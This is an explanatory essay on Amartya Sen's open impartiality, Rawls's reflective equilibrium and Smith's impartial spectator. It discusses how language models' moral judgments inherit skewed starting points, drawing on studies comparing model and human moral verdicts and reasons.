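# Open impartiality and the use of distant moral perspectives in AI moral reflection

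## What is a skewed starting point, and why might careful reasoning fail to correct it?

Open impartiality is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's term for fairness that exposes local bias by also calling on judgments from outside one's own group. Sen, drawing on Adam Smith, was writing about human arguments over justice, but the idea also bears on artificial intelligence because people now take moral questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The moral judgments in a model's answers come from the particular texts it was trained on, the people who rated its answers, and the company that wrote its rules.

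A reasoner begins reflection with certain judgments, principles and general theories about the world. This starting point is skewed when it leans toward the views of some communities because of where the reasoner happened to learn, whatever the merits of those views. Everyone's starting point is skewed to some degree. Parochialism is the further mistake of treating the assumptions of one's own community as if they held for everyone. Whether careful reasoning corrects the skew depends on what such reasoning involves, which moral philosophers have described fairly precisely.

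### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

The American philosopher John Rawls named the account reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The term refers both to a method, in which a reasoner revises their judgments and principles in light of each other, and to the state the method aims for, in which the judgments and principles fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

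The method starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments a person makes with care and confidence. Most concern particular cases, though a general conviction such as "one ought to keep one's promises" can also count. Rawls requires only that the person know the relevant facts, be calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer.

A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), describes the method in five steps. Suppose Maria's friend has a good job in one city and a father in another who can no longer live alone. The friend asks Maria, who has no stake in the matter, whether she has to move back.

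1. Maria collects her initial judgments. Nobody has to give up a career for a parent. Leaving the father without any help would be wrong. The friend's brother is selfish and ought to do it himself. And, faintly, a daughter owes her father something that money cannot pay.
2. She filters them. The handout discards judgments that people make in ignorance of the facts, while upset, with something to gain, or with little confidence, and also judgments that do not last. The thought about the brother goes, because it came to Maria right after a quarrel with him. The faint thought about the daughter goes too, since Maria is not sure of it. The remaining two are her considered judgments.
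3. She proposes a principle to account for them: people owe care only to those they have chosen to take on, such as their own children.
4. She looks for conflicts. The principle implies that the friend may leave her father with nothing, and Maria is sure that this would be wrong. She can give up the judgment or change the principle. She changes the principle, so that people also owe close relatives any help that costs them little.
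5. She repeats the fourth step with other cases, a sick aunt, a brother in debt, until nothing clashes.

Maria then advises her friend to keep the job and arrange for a carer. She has reasoned carefully throughout, but she began very confident that a person has a claim to her own career, and she ended with a more orderly version of the same belief. Someone who grew up where caring for parents is among the most important duties could follow the same five steps just as carefully and tell the friend to move home. The recipe does not specify which of two conflicting beliefs to revise in the fourth step, so in practice people tend to keep the one they hold more deeply.

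### The narrow form and the wide form

Maria reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. She adjusted her principles to her own judgments, removed some inconsistencies, and faced no serious criticism from another moral outlook. Even this narrow form can lead people to conclusions they didn't expect. Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method after Rawls, gives an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people at first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some change their minds when they notice that everyone ages and nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lives, need not treat any person worse than another.

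But Daniels also points out that one person's narrow equilibrium may be utilitarian (roughly, whatever does the most good overall is right) and another's libertarian. The narrow form provides no way to decide which to accept. It describes a person's moral outlook, much as a grammar describes how a person speaks, but doesn't settle whether the person ought to have that outlook.

Rawls therefore preferred a wide reflective equilibrium, in which the reasoner considers every principle that might plausibly fit and the philosophical arguments for each. Daniels's version, now the standard one, requires coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, moral principles, and background theories. These theories cover things like what a person is, what morality does for a society, and findings from psychology and economics. If Maria went on to the wide form, she would have to address the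 utilitarian case for whatever arrangement leaves the family best off, evidence on how old people fare under paid care, and perhaps a theory that family ties partly make people who they are, any of which could overturn her advice.

Daniels adds a condition, the independence constraint, to keep the wide form from being circular. Some nontrivial part of the considered judgments that support the principles must share no members with some nontrivial part of those that support the background theories. Suppose Maria believes that human beings are fundamentally independent choosers, but only because she is certain that nobody owes a parent a particular career. The theory then gives her principle no support beyond what that judgment already gave it.

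### Can coherence repair bad inputs?

The oldest complaint against reflective equilibrium is that making beliefs consistent is worth little if the beliefs were poor to begin with. Richard Brandt made this complaint in 1979, and Weissbord quotes the main passages in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Brandt observed that people's moral beliefs depend largely on the tradition they were raised in, which is a reason not to use those beliefs as a test of anything. On this view, a firm conviction is no more credible than a fiction, and making a set of fictions coherent does not make them more credible. Brandt wanted people to step outside their own tradition and evaluate it from there. He thought that reflective equilibrium ruled this out in principle and could produce only "a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

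In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer offers an account of where skewed moral intuitions come from. Most people would throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but most would refuse to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the same trolley. Singer argues that humans evolved in small groups where all violence was at close quarters, so they have a strong emotional response to pushing someone and none to throwing a switch. This explains the difference but does not justify it. Singer's cultural example is closer to the skew discussed here: people who no longer accept Christian authority may still have intuitions about suicide and euthanasia left behind by nearly two thousand years of Christian dominance in their societies. Singer concludes that there is little point in building a theory to match judgments with such a history.

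Defenders answer that this objection applies only to the narrow form. In the wide form, Singer's evolutionary story is itself a background theory, and a reasoner who finds it convincing can discount or discard the judgments it discredits. Singer anticipated this reply and thought it saved the method only by making it "close to vacuous", because judgments hardly constrain the result if any of them can be discarded. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes much of this but holds that the method still forbids certifying or excluding any class of judgments in advance. Brandt's alternative was to choose moral principles by consulting desires that survive exposure to facts and logic. Daniels replies that this procedure doesn't get outside the tradition either, because the social structures that bias people's moral judgments also shape their desires.

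The defenders seem right that the wide form can correct a skewed start, so Brandt's "in principle" objection was too strong. But several features of the method make this correction less likely than it sounds.

A skewed starting point can affect which alternatives a person considers. Nobody can consider every possible principle. Rawls acknowledged this, and in *A Theory of Justice* he settled for a comparison with "a few other familiar views". Which views are familiar depends on the starting point. Maria will probably think of utilitarianism before any theory in which duties to parents come first. If she never thinks of such a theory, reasoning carefully about utilitarianism won't correct the omission.

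An outside theory may also fail to correct a skewed starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories and principles affect the equilibrium only through the considered judgments of the person deliberating. If the theory doesn't persuade that person, the equilibrium doesn't change, and the person assesses the theory using the same judgments that may be skewed.

The filter can make a skewed starting point worse. It removes judgments that come from haste, anger or self-interest, but it keeps a prejudice that someone has held calmly and confidently since childhood. It also discards hesitant judgments, which may be the ones that could have helped. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. The filter removes that pull, so only the far-right commitments remain.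 In Maria's case, it removed the faint thought that a daughter owes her father something more.

Expertise may not correct a skewed starting point. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found that the order and wording of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced the effect. Order effects are a different fault from cultural skew, but the study is evidence against the hope that practised reasoners correct the judgments they start from.

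### The same steps in the training of a language model

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers have arrived at something like this method without intending to. Alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with human values, and LLM stands for large language model. The paper is philosophical and contains no experiment. Its comparison is roughly as follows.

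| Part of the method | Maria | A language model, following Brophy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Her first reactions | The raw text of the training data, with all its contradictions |
| Filter | Dropping what she thought in anger or doubt | Hand-picked example answers; people's rankings of the model's answers |
| Principles | "People owe care to those they have chosen to take on" | Written rules, and the general tendencies that training leaves in the model |
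| Background theories | Psychology, theories of the person | Ethical theories, law and science, but also the written rules and other standing instructions |
| Mutual revision | Going back and forth between cases and principle | Repeated rounds of answering, criticism and retraining |

Two techniques account for most of the right-hand column. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rank highly. In Constitutional AI, developed by the company Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and AI feedback replaces much of the human rating.

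In reflective equilibrium, a firmly held judgment about a case can force a change in the principle, as happened in Maria's fourth step. But in Constitutional AI as Brophy describes it, correction runs only from the constitution to the answers. Developers do issue new versions of these documents, but then the developer is the one reflecting. Brophy accepts this and says that the designers do the genuine reflective critique, while the model's "judgments" are outputs and its "principles" are parameter settings.

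The constitution also appears in two rows of the table, as a principle and as a background theory. Daniels's independence constraint is meant to prevent this, because a background theory should provide an independent check on the principles, and a document cannot provide an independent check on itself. Brophy also notes that real background theories have support from their own fields, whereas a constitution is backed only by its developer. Brophy therefore thinks a model that learns from narrow feedback or a single constitution risks parochialism, and suggests using feedback from many constituencies and more than one constitution.

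A model that reasons at length about the friend and her father repeats the process on a smaller scale within a single answer. It can compare cases, propose a principle and revise it, but it starts from whatever judgments it acquired in training.

### How the judgments of models lean

Researchers have begun to measure those judgments against human ones, and the gaps they find are not small.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, examined how often AI models leave religion out of answers where people might expect it. They assembled 343 questions on topics such as grief, marriage, honesty and purpose, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. None were directly about religion. A panel of 1,125 people in the United States rated how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and the typical rating was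 "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions with the widest gap between what people expected and what models did, put each to 27 models, and had another model check whether each answer mentioned religion in any way. About one answer in twelve (8.4%) did.

That figure exaggerates how often the models leave religion out of ordinary advice, since it comes from the questions with the widest gap. The correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour across all 343 questions is a better guide, and it was weak, at 0.257. The marking may also have been stricter than the stated rule, because one of the paper's two sample answers marked as containing no religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper is also inconsistent about which themes have the most omissions, with grief among the better-scoring themes in its results but among the worst in its discussion.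 The researchers work at universities with religious affiliations, which may explain why they looked for this omission and not another. The general finding holds despite these problems. Wingate and colleagues also read the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic and found almost no mention of religion, so the models' tendency to omit it probably does not come from an explicit instruction.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measurement. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts and dropped any that a model could still recognise as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments on it, then compared the share of "acceptable"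 verdicts. If 60% of the human verdicts and 35% of the model's are "acceptable", the gap is 0.25, which is the average for the best single models. The models agreed with people on dilemmas where human judgment was nearly unanimous, but where people split evenly, the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34, because the models tended to settle on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that both groups invoked into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common kinds made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, but the models relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the human ones, which suggests that Maria's friend would hear a good deal from a model about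 her right to her own life. The models tested are old (they included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini), and people who comment on an English-language Reddit forum don't represent humanity as a whole. The gap might well be wider with a more varied group.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested whether newer models that reach the same moral verdicts as people do so for the same reasons. They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions. Three people judged each item and, for most kinds of item, picked their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of items, which is excellent by the usual standard.

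The reasons matched much less closely. In one item, someone asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the reply is "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The pattern held across the items about duties and excuses, where "irrelevant" was the most common human choice (37.9%) and "morally wrong" was the most common choice of the leading models (57.0%). When people gave a moral principle as their reason in these items, they most often named promise-keeping, which the models named much less often. The human data come from only five annotators of broadly Central European background, and the reason a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

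The annotators also disagreed a good deal with one another. For everyday wrongs, Machidon and colleagues scored the overlap between two sets of reasons from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). Two people scored 0.42 on average, a person and a model scored 0.35, and two of the leading models scored 0.69. The models resembled one another much more than people did, even though three different companies built them. Russo and colleagues found something similar. When they pooled the verdicts of many models into a panel, the average gap from human judgment fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. A model that checks its moral reasoning against another model's will mostly find the same reasons, so it is unclear where a correction could come from.

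## What is the difference between open and closed impartiality?

People can look for corrections to their moral views from those whose moral upbringing was different. Sen argued for this in a 2002 article, "Open and Closed Impartiality", and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009). He distinguishes two kinds of impartiality by whose judgments a person consults. In closed impartiality, the person consults only members of the society that the judgment concerns, which Sen calls the focal group. In open impartiality, the person also consults people outside that group, to expose biases that its members share.

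Suppose Maria's friend is unsure of Maria's advice and asks ten neighbours who know neither her nor her father. They have nothing to gain, and they weigh her interests and her father's equally. But if all ten grew up believing that a career is a person's own affair, being fair will never lead them to question that belief. This group is closed, and she would open it by also asking people from places where most adult children expect to live with their parents. She can still listen to her neighbours, since Sen thinks people need judgments from both near and far.

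### Smith's impartial spectator

Sen takes the idea from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith proposed that people judge conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake in them. The device relies on sympathy, which Smith used in a wider sense than the modern one to mean imagining oneself in another person's situation and so coming to feel something like what that person feels. An onlooker who does this approves of the person's feeling if he comes to share it, and thinks it excessive if his own is much weaker. Real onlookers have favourites and grudges, so Smith asks people to imagine one who has none. A man furious with his brother over a small debt can ask how angry a fair stranger would be in his place, and he will usually conclude that the stranger would be less angry than he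 is.

The debt example concerns self-interest. Sen also wants the spectator to question customs that a whole community accepts, which is harder. He quotes Smith's remark that we cannot judge our own motives unless we "remove ourselves, as it were, from our own natural station" and see them as other people would. He also quotes Smith's claim that a friend's conversation calms us, a stranger's calms us more, and we learn the most self-command from the onlooker who indulges us least. But this second passage is about composure, and a stranger from our own neighborhood could have the same effect. Smith's discussion of infanticide is better evidence that he cared about distance from one's own society.

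Smith wrote that almost all the states of ancient Greece allowed parents to abandon a newborn to hunger or wild animals when it was inconvenient to raise. The Athenians, whom he considered polite and civilised, saw nothing to blame in this, and neither did their philosophers, who "ought to have been more just and accurate". Aristotle thought that magistrates should often encourage the practice, and Plato, for all his evident love of mankind, nowhere condemned it. Smith thought long custom had led the philosophers to defend it with far-fetched arguments about the public good. Since they were exceptionally careful reasoners, the example suggests that careful reasoning may not be enough to make people question the customs of their own society.

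Sen thinks that the Greeks were also short of information. They did not know of societies that forbade infanticide and got along well, so they could believe that a city needed the practice. Anyone in their position might have believed the same. A traveller's report of a thriving city that raised all its newborns would have removed a premise from the argument for infanticide without adding a new moral principle. A distant perspective can therefore help by supplying a fact about what is possible, even to someone who rejects the values of the people it comes from.

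### Rawls's original position

Sen contrasts Smith's spectator with the original position, the thought experiment at the centre of Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as free and equal, with a "veil of ignorance" that deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. Because they don't know whether they are rich or poor, they cannot rig the rules in their own favour. Rawls argued that the parties, wary of ending up at the bottom, would agree on two principles. The first protects equal basic liberties, and the second requires fair opportunity and permits only those inequalities that most benefit the worst off.

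Sen admires this demanding form of impartiality, but it is closed because the parties all belong to one society. Rawls describes them as citizens born into the society where they will lead their lives, and he asks the reader to treat that society as having no relations with any other. He admits that this is "a considerable abstraction" but defends it as a way to concentrate on the main questions "free from distracting details". Sen objects that the abstraction also excludes the experience of other countries.

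Closed impartiality is like negotiation, which involves only the parties to a deal, while open impartiality is like arbitration, where a fair arbitrator can come from anywhere. Sen warns that the comparison is imperfect, because Smith's spectator does not issue a ruling. The people responsible for the decision still make it, after hearing how the matter looks to someone else.

Rawls himself considered the impartial spectator and saw no conflict with his own theory. He suggested that an ideally rational and impartial spectator might approve of a society exactly when it met the principles that the parties in his original position would choose, in which case the spectator would add nothing. Sen replies that Rawls was describing an ideal observer with no particular vantage point, while Smith wanted people to consider how things look to real spectators in other places.

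### Two reasons for hearing a voice

The parties in the original position have a say because the rules will bind them. Sen calls this membership entitlement, meaning that a person's judgment counts because the person is directly involved. A judgment may also count because the person's perspective, and the reasons behind it, help others see the matter better. Sen calls this enlightenment relevance, and it does not depend on being involved. For example, a retired nurse in another country has no part in the affairs of Maria's friend, but if the nurse has watched many old people settle into paid care, or fail to, the friend has good reason to ask her about it.

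People often answer a claim about enlightenment relevance as if it were a claim about membership, and Sen gives an example from the United States Supreme Court. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the majority ruled out the death sentence for crimes committed as a minor, even if the execution would take place in adulthood. The case started an argument about whether American judges should consider foreign judgments. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, accused the majority of deferring to "like-minded foreigners". At his confirmation hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts objected to relying on a German judge because no president accountable to the American people had appointed that judge. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority, asked why she should not consult a foreign judge as readily as a professor's law review article.

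Roberts objects on grounds of membership entitlement, and he is right that a German judge has no authority over American defendants. But a law professor has none either, and nobody thinks that a judge who reads the professor's article has handed over the decision, so Ginsburg's comparison answers Roberts. Sen adds that a foreign judgment can be useful in a way that a local article may not be, because an American professor is likely to share more of an American judge's assumptions.

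Sen asks people to examine the arguments for or against a practice, rather than count the countries that follow it. The bare fact that most of Europe does without capital punishment need not sway anyone in the United States or China, but they should consider the arguments Europeans give against it. Europeans should likewise examine the arguments that Americans and Chinese people give in its favour. Someone may listen to all the foreign arguments on a subject and reject every one, though critics of openness often assume that listening to a distant view means deferring to it.

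### Prejudices that everyone shares

Sen makes three objections to closed impartiality, and the one closest to Smith's concern is procedural parochialism. A closed procedure removes each member's bias toward their own interests, but it isn't designed to remove a bias that all the members share.

If the citizens of ancient Athens had chosen their laws behind a veil of ignorance, none of them would have known whether they were rich or poor, so none could have tilted the law on newborns toward parents in their own position. They could all still have believed that a city needs infanticide. A defender of Rawls might answer that each party would have to consider that they could be the abandoned child. That is true if newborns count as members of the society, but by Athenian custom they did not fully count.

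A better defence is that the veil is supposed to hide social and historical circumstances, so parties behind it would not know that they were Athenians and could not appeal to Athenian custom. But the parties are imaginary, so a real person has to work out what they would choose and decide which general facts about human societies they may take for granted. An Athenian who has never heard of a city without infanticide will include among those facts the belief that cities need it.

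Sen notes that certain communitarians welcome local priorities because they think moral standards properly grow out of a community's shared life. His extreme case is the Taliban government of Afghanistan, which insisted that only Islamic clerics committed to the Shariah should try Osama bin Laden. The Taliban accepted in principle that the judges should do bin Laden no personal favours, but they wanted impartiality among people who already accepted one religious code. That position is consistent, but parochialism becomes an internal problem for a theory that aims, as Sen thinks Rawls's does, to do more than work out the customs of one place.

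The outside view can also be a non-Western one. Sen's list of practices that would benefit from scrutiny from a distance includes the stoning of women for adultery under the Taliban and the selective abortion of female foetuses in China, Korea and parts of India. It also includes the death penalty in China and the United States.

Rawls's defenders have two main replies. Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, grants that an outsider may help a group to notice its prejudices but calls this "an entirely contingent matter". He argues that it cannot count against Rawls, because the whole point of the original position is to secure impartiality. Riley is right that outsiders sometimes bring nothing useful, or bring prejudices of their own, but Sen can accept this. A medical second opinion is also useful only sometimes, yet a hospital that never allowed one would still have defective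 procedures.

The other reply is that Rawls's theory contains more than the original position. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that the theory has plenty of room for openness because of the original position's role in public reason and because of reflective equilibrium. Public reason is Rawls's term for the kind of argument citizens owe one another on basic political questions. Reflective equilibrium allows a person to reject a principle that the original position yields, and the objection that prompts this can come from any country. Valentini argues more broadly that Sen's whole critique misdescribes what Rawls and his followers are trying to do.

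Sen and Elmore disagree less on this point than they seem to. Sen says outright in *The Idea of Justice* that reflective equilibrium has no such restriction, and he calls it preposterous to accuse Rawls himself of parochialism. He is criticising one device within Rawls's theory. Elmore's defence therefore succeeds against anyone who says that Rawls shuts out foreign views altogether, but it does not refute Sen's narrower claim, because a method can admit outside views without requiring anyone to look for them.

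Sen faults Rawls for offering no procedural guarantee against local prejudice, but Sen offers none either. He says that an open procedure can, and in some cases must, call on outside judgments, but he gives no rule for which judgments, how many, or when to stop. His argument still supports the claim that a reasoner who wants to detect shared bias should make a deliberate effort to hear outsiders, though this is a weaker claim than his criticism of Rawls would suggest.

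### People outside the agreement

Sen's charge of exclusionary neglect is that a closed group may ignore people who do not belong to it but whose lives its decisions affect. The problem concerns interests, and it would exist even if the group had no prejudices. In Sen's phrase, there can be "much vexation without representation". Sen points out that the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected the lives of hundreds of millions of people elsewhere, in Afghanistan and Iraq and well beyond. American management of the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 did the same through trade.

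Rawls addressed foreigners in his later work by proposing a second original position, in which representatives of whole peoples settle the rules between them. Sen considers this too coarse, because many dealings across borders are not between one people and another. A multinational company registers and pays tax wherever suits it, so its conduct is hard to describe as one nation's treatment of another. An American feminist who works to improve the position of women in Sudan may act out of solidarity with other women, which does not depend on the American nation's sympathy for the Sudanese nation.

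The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a more thorough repair, which is to put every human being into a single original position. Sen calls a worldwide social contract "deeply unrealistic" because no global institutions exist to carry it out. Riley replies that the original position was always hypothetical, so it is unclear why a larger one would be unrealistic. Pogge has also drawn practical proposals from the larger version, including a global tax on the extraction of non-renewable resources, with the proceeds going to the world's poorest people. Riley's argument is stronger, since a thought experiment needs no world government and Sen himself says that global discussion can be useful without one.

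A theorist can fix exclusionary neglect in a one-country original position by enlarging the group, which keeps the procedure closed. Enlarging the group does not fix procedural parochialism. Behind the veil of ignorance everyone reasons alike, and Rawls himself remarked that the parties have no differences to negotiate. Adding a billion people gives the parties more interests to protect but no new way of looking at the question, because the veil has removed the experiences that would make a Sudanese farmer's view differ from an Oxford professor's. This is a good reason to keep Sen's two grounds for hearing a voice separate, since a procedure can give due weight to the interests of everyone affected without drawing on any of their perspectives.

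### A group that its own decision changes

The remaining charge, inclusionary incoherence, is that a closed group may be impossible to specify when its decision affects who belongs to it. Economic and social rules influence who marries whom, how many children they have and who moves abroad, so the choice of rules helps determine which people will exist to live under them.

In Sen's example, institutions A would lead to a population of 5 million, and institutions B would lead to the same 5 million people plus 1 million more. The question is who takes part in the choice between them.

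- If all 6 million take part and choose A, then 1 million of the people who chose will never exist.
- If only the 5 million take part and choose B, then 1 million people will live under rules that they had no part in choosing.

In both cases, the assumed membership is wrong. The other combinations are consistent, because choosing B results in a population of 6 million and choosing A results in 5 million. But if a group of 6 million would choose B and a group of 5 million would choose A, there are two consistent answers and no way to decide between them.

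Sen rejects the reply that the parties are only representatives, because representatives have to represent some definite group. He grants that the difficulty would disappear if the size of a population made no difference to how it should organise itself and if every possible group had the same priorities and values. He thinks neither assumption is easy to make.

Riley proposes a simpler solution: let the original position represent the generation now alive. That group is fixed before anyone chooses, and Rawls does not have to give every possible person a voice. This removes the incoherence, but the extra million people in Sen's example would then live under institutions that other people chose for them, which replaces the logical problem with exclusionary neglect of future people.

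Smith's spectator avoids the puzzle by being outside the group. Sen admits that the spectator would still face the very hard question of how large a population ought to be, on which being an outsider gives no obvious advantage. Of the three charges, this one gives open impartiality the least support, because a reader could fully accept that contracts between members have this awkwardness without concluding that distant judgments are worth hearing.

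### Can an imagined onlooker see past local custom?

Sen's case against Rawls would be much weaker if the spectator were just as parochial, and several scholars think it is, at least in Smith's own version. In *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, Richardson (2021) describes the objection that living with others shapes people's consciences, so a person who lives among prejudiced people is likely to have a prejudiced conscience.

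Smith supplies much of the material for this objection. He held that a human being who grew up entirely alone could not judge his own character any more than the beauty of his own face, because society is the mirror in which people first see both. A person learns to imagine a spectator by noticing how actual spectators react. If all of them accept infanticide, the imagined spectator probably will too. On this reading, Smith's example counts against Sen. Aristotle could have asked how an impartial onlooker would regard the abandonment of newborns, but he would most likely have imagined a fair-minded Greek. The criticism came from Smith, writing in Scotland some two thousand years later.

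In *Distant voices*, Fraser (2012) questions Sen's interpretation of Smith, whether people can do what the spectator requires, and whether the device would work in a case like infanticide. Fraser concludes that Sen's theory has too little grounding to challenge entrenched beliefs and may leave them in "a limbo of fragile co-existence".

A closed group can correct itself to some extent, because its members can hold it to values it already professes, as American opponents of slavery did when they quoted the Declaration of Independence. This works when the group's professed values include one that supports the criticism. An Athenian critic of infanticide would have needed a principle that Athenians already accepted but had failed to apply to newborns, and would still have had to overcome the belief that the city could not manage without infanticide.

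Richardson defends Smith by pointing out that people also mix with outsiders, and that this contact helps form their conscience. A merchant who has traded with foreigners for twenty years will imagine a different spectator than a neighbour who has never left the valley would. This defence seems right, but it makes the imagined spectator depend on real ones, so it offers little to anyone who hoped to get the benefit of distance through imagination alone.

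Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account*, reach a similar position from Sen's side. They accept that Sen's reading is somewhat unfaithful to Smith, but reply that Sen was building a theory of justice, not writing a commentary. Smith distinguished the "man within", the imagined spectator who is a person's own conscience, from the "man without", the real onlooker who praises or blames that person. Sen's spectators resemble the man without because they take part in public discussion and say things that nobody in the group had thought of. The man within corresponds more closely to what Bréban and Gilardone call common beliefs, the views of justice that, in Sen's account, a community already holds.

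This answer succeeds, but it changes what Sen can claim. If the spectator is a real outsider, the objection that an imagined one would be parochial no longer applies. But then a person practises open impartiality by finding out what people elsewhere think, and cannot do so by sitting alone and trying to be fair. Smith had noticed something similar: in a passage that Sen quotes, the man within often needs the presence of a real spectator to wake him. (Whether a language model could serve as such an onlooker is a separate question.)

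Bréban and Gilardone then take up a doubt that Shapiro raised in 2011 about why public discussion should change people's beliefs, and make them more impartial, if neither self-interest nor coercion forces the change. Sen does not explain how this happens. Bréban and Gilardone think that Smith's theory of sympathy can, because it shows how the man without influences the man within. Smith thought that people like others to share their feelings and are uneasy when others do not. Someone who meets disapproval imagines how the matter looks to the onlooker, realizes that the onlooker cannot sympathize with the feeling behind the conduct, and begins to adjust. After enough such encounters, the imagined spectator changes as well.

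The wish for agreement plausibly explains why beliefs change, but it explains less convincingly why they would change for the better. It could lead a person to adopt a foreign prejudice, or to return to the views of their neighbours, whose disapproval is easier to feel than a stranger's because they are there every day. To explain why the change should be an improvement, Sen needs the other half of his view, that the listener examines the reasons behind a distant judgment and remains free to reject it.

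### Convictions that do not translate into reasons

That answer assumes that people from different traditions can state their views as reasons for others to examine. Mei's *Are Reasons Enough?* doubts that they always can. Drawing on Paul Ricoeur, Mei argues that people's deepest ethical convictions belong to an inherited order of meanings and lose much of their content outside it. Two groups may therefore agree on shared reasons without changing the convictions that actually move them. One of Mei's examples is how economists treat land as a factor of production. A people who regard a valley as the resting place of their ancestors can join a discussion of the valley's worth only by leaving out most of what they wanted to say.

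Sen's partial reply is that writers on the difficulties of cross-cultural communication sometimes mistake a lack of agreement for a lack of understanding, although two sides can genuinely disagree only if each understands what is in dispute. But Mei is worried about discussions that never reach genuine disagreement, because one side has restated the other's view in its own terms and is assessing the restatement. Mei's remedy, taken from Ricoeur, is for each side to learn the history and nuances of the other's tradition before anyone looks for common reasons. This is compatible with open impartiality, but it requires much more of the listener.

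The difficulty arises even in Maria's case. One of her first judgments, a faint one, was that a daughter owes her father something that money cannot pay. She ended with the principle that people owe close relatives any help that requires little sacrifice. She could try to fit the faint judgment into this principle by supposing that a daughter owes her father more, and so should accept a greater sacrifice. Someone raised to think of care for parents as one of the most important duties might say that she had misunderstood, and that the size of the sacrifice was the wrong thing to ask about. Maria could still disagree, but she would need to hear the explanation first.

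## Can a judgment be objective and still depend on where it is made?

Maria and a critic who grew up putting parents first see a daughter's duty differently. If each woman's view only reflects her upbringing, neither can learn from the other, and consulting people far away is pointless. In *Objectivity and Position*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, Sen (1992) argued that a judgment can depend on the position of the person making it and still be objective. He developed the argument a year later in the paper "Positional Objectivity".

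The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a common idea of objectivity as "the view from nowhere": a view is more objective the less it relies on the viewer's makeup and place in the world. Sen finds this helpful but incomplete, because every observation is made from somewhere, and people have to construct any view from nowhere out of views from particular places. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of objectivity. A view has positional objectivity if anyone in the same specified position would share it, and trans-positional objectivity if people reach it by comparing and critically combining what they see from several positions.

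### The moon, the umbrella and skilled work

The moon looks small from the earth. It did not look small to Neil Armstrong when he stood on it, but anyone on earth can confirm that it looks small from there, and this is consistent with everything astronomers know about the moon's mass. Sen contrasts this with subjective views, which originate in the mind or are peculiar to one person. His example of a view that originates in the mind is that of an honest racist who is certain that members of some race have terrible defects but has never tried to observe any.

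People can draw false conclusions from how things look. The sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth. Someone who knows nothing about the effect of distance might conclude that they are the same size, and so might anyone else with the same view and the same ignorance. Sen calls such a belief an objective illusion, meaning that it is positionally objective but false. He traces the term to Marx, and *Capability, objectivity and "false consciousness"* examines this influence.

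In Sen's next example, a terrified person sees a rolled umbrella in someone's hand and takes it for a gun. Whether this perception is positionally objective depends on what counts as part of his position. If only the umbrella and the good light count, it isn't, because other people standing there would see an umbrella. If his terror counts too, it is, because others can understand why anyone so frightened would see a gun, even though there isn't one. Sen notes that this matters for the "reasonable man" of legal argument, since a court may have to decide whether to imagine that man as calm or as frightened as the defendant.

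The hardest of these cases is a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women are worse at them. Sen denies that this belief is positionally objective for people who live in such a society, because living there does not force anyone to hold it. A resident can point out, without help from outsiders, that no woman has had the chance to learn the work. The belief becomes positionally objective only if the description of a person's position also includes their schooling, social conditioning and tendency to conform.

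### Why a complete description proves too much

If every belief has causes, then a long enough list of those causes will describe a position from which anyone would hold that belief. The honest racist's opinion would be positionally objective if the list included the habits of mind that produced it. Sen accepts this consequence. But if every belief is positionally objective from some position, the term no longer distinguishes a sound observation from a prejudice.

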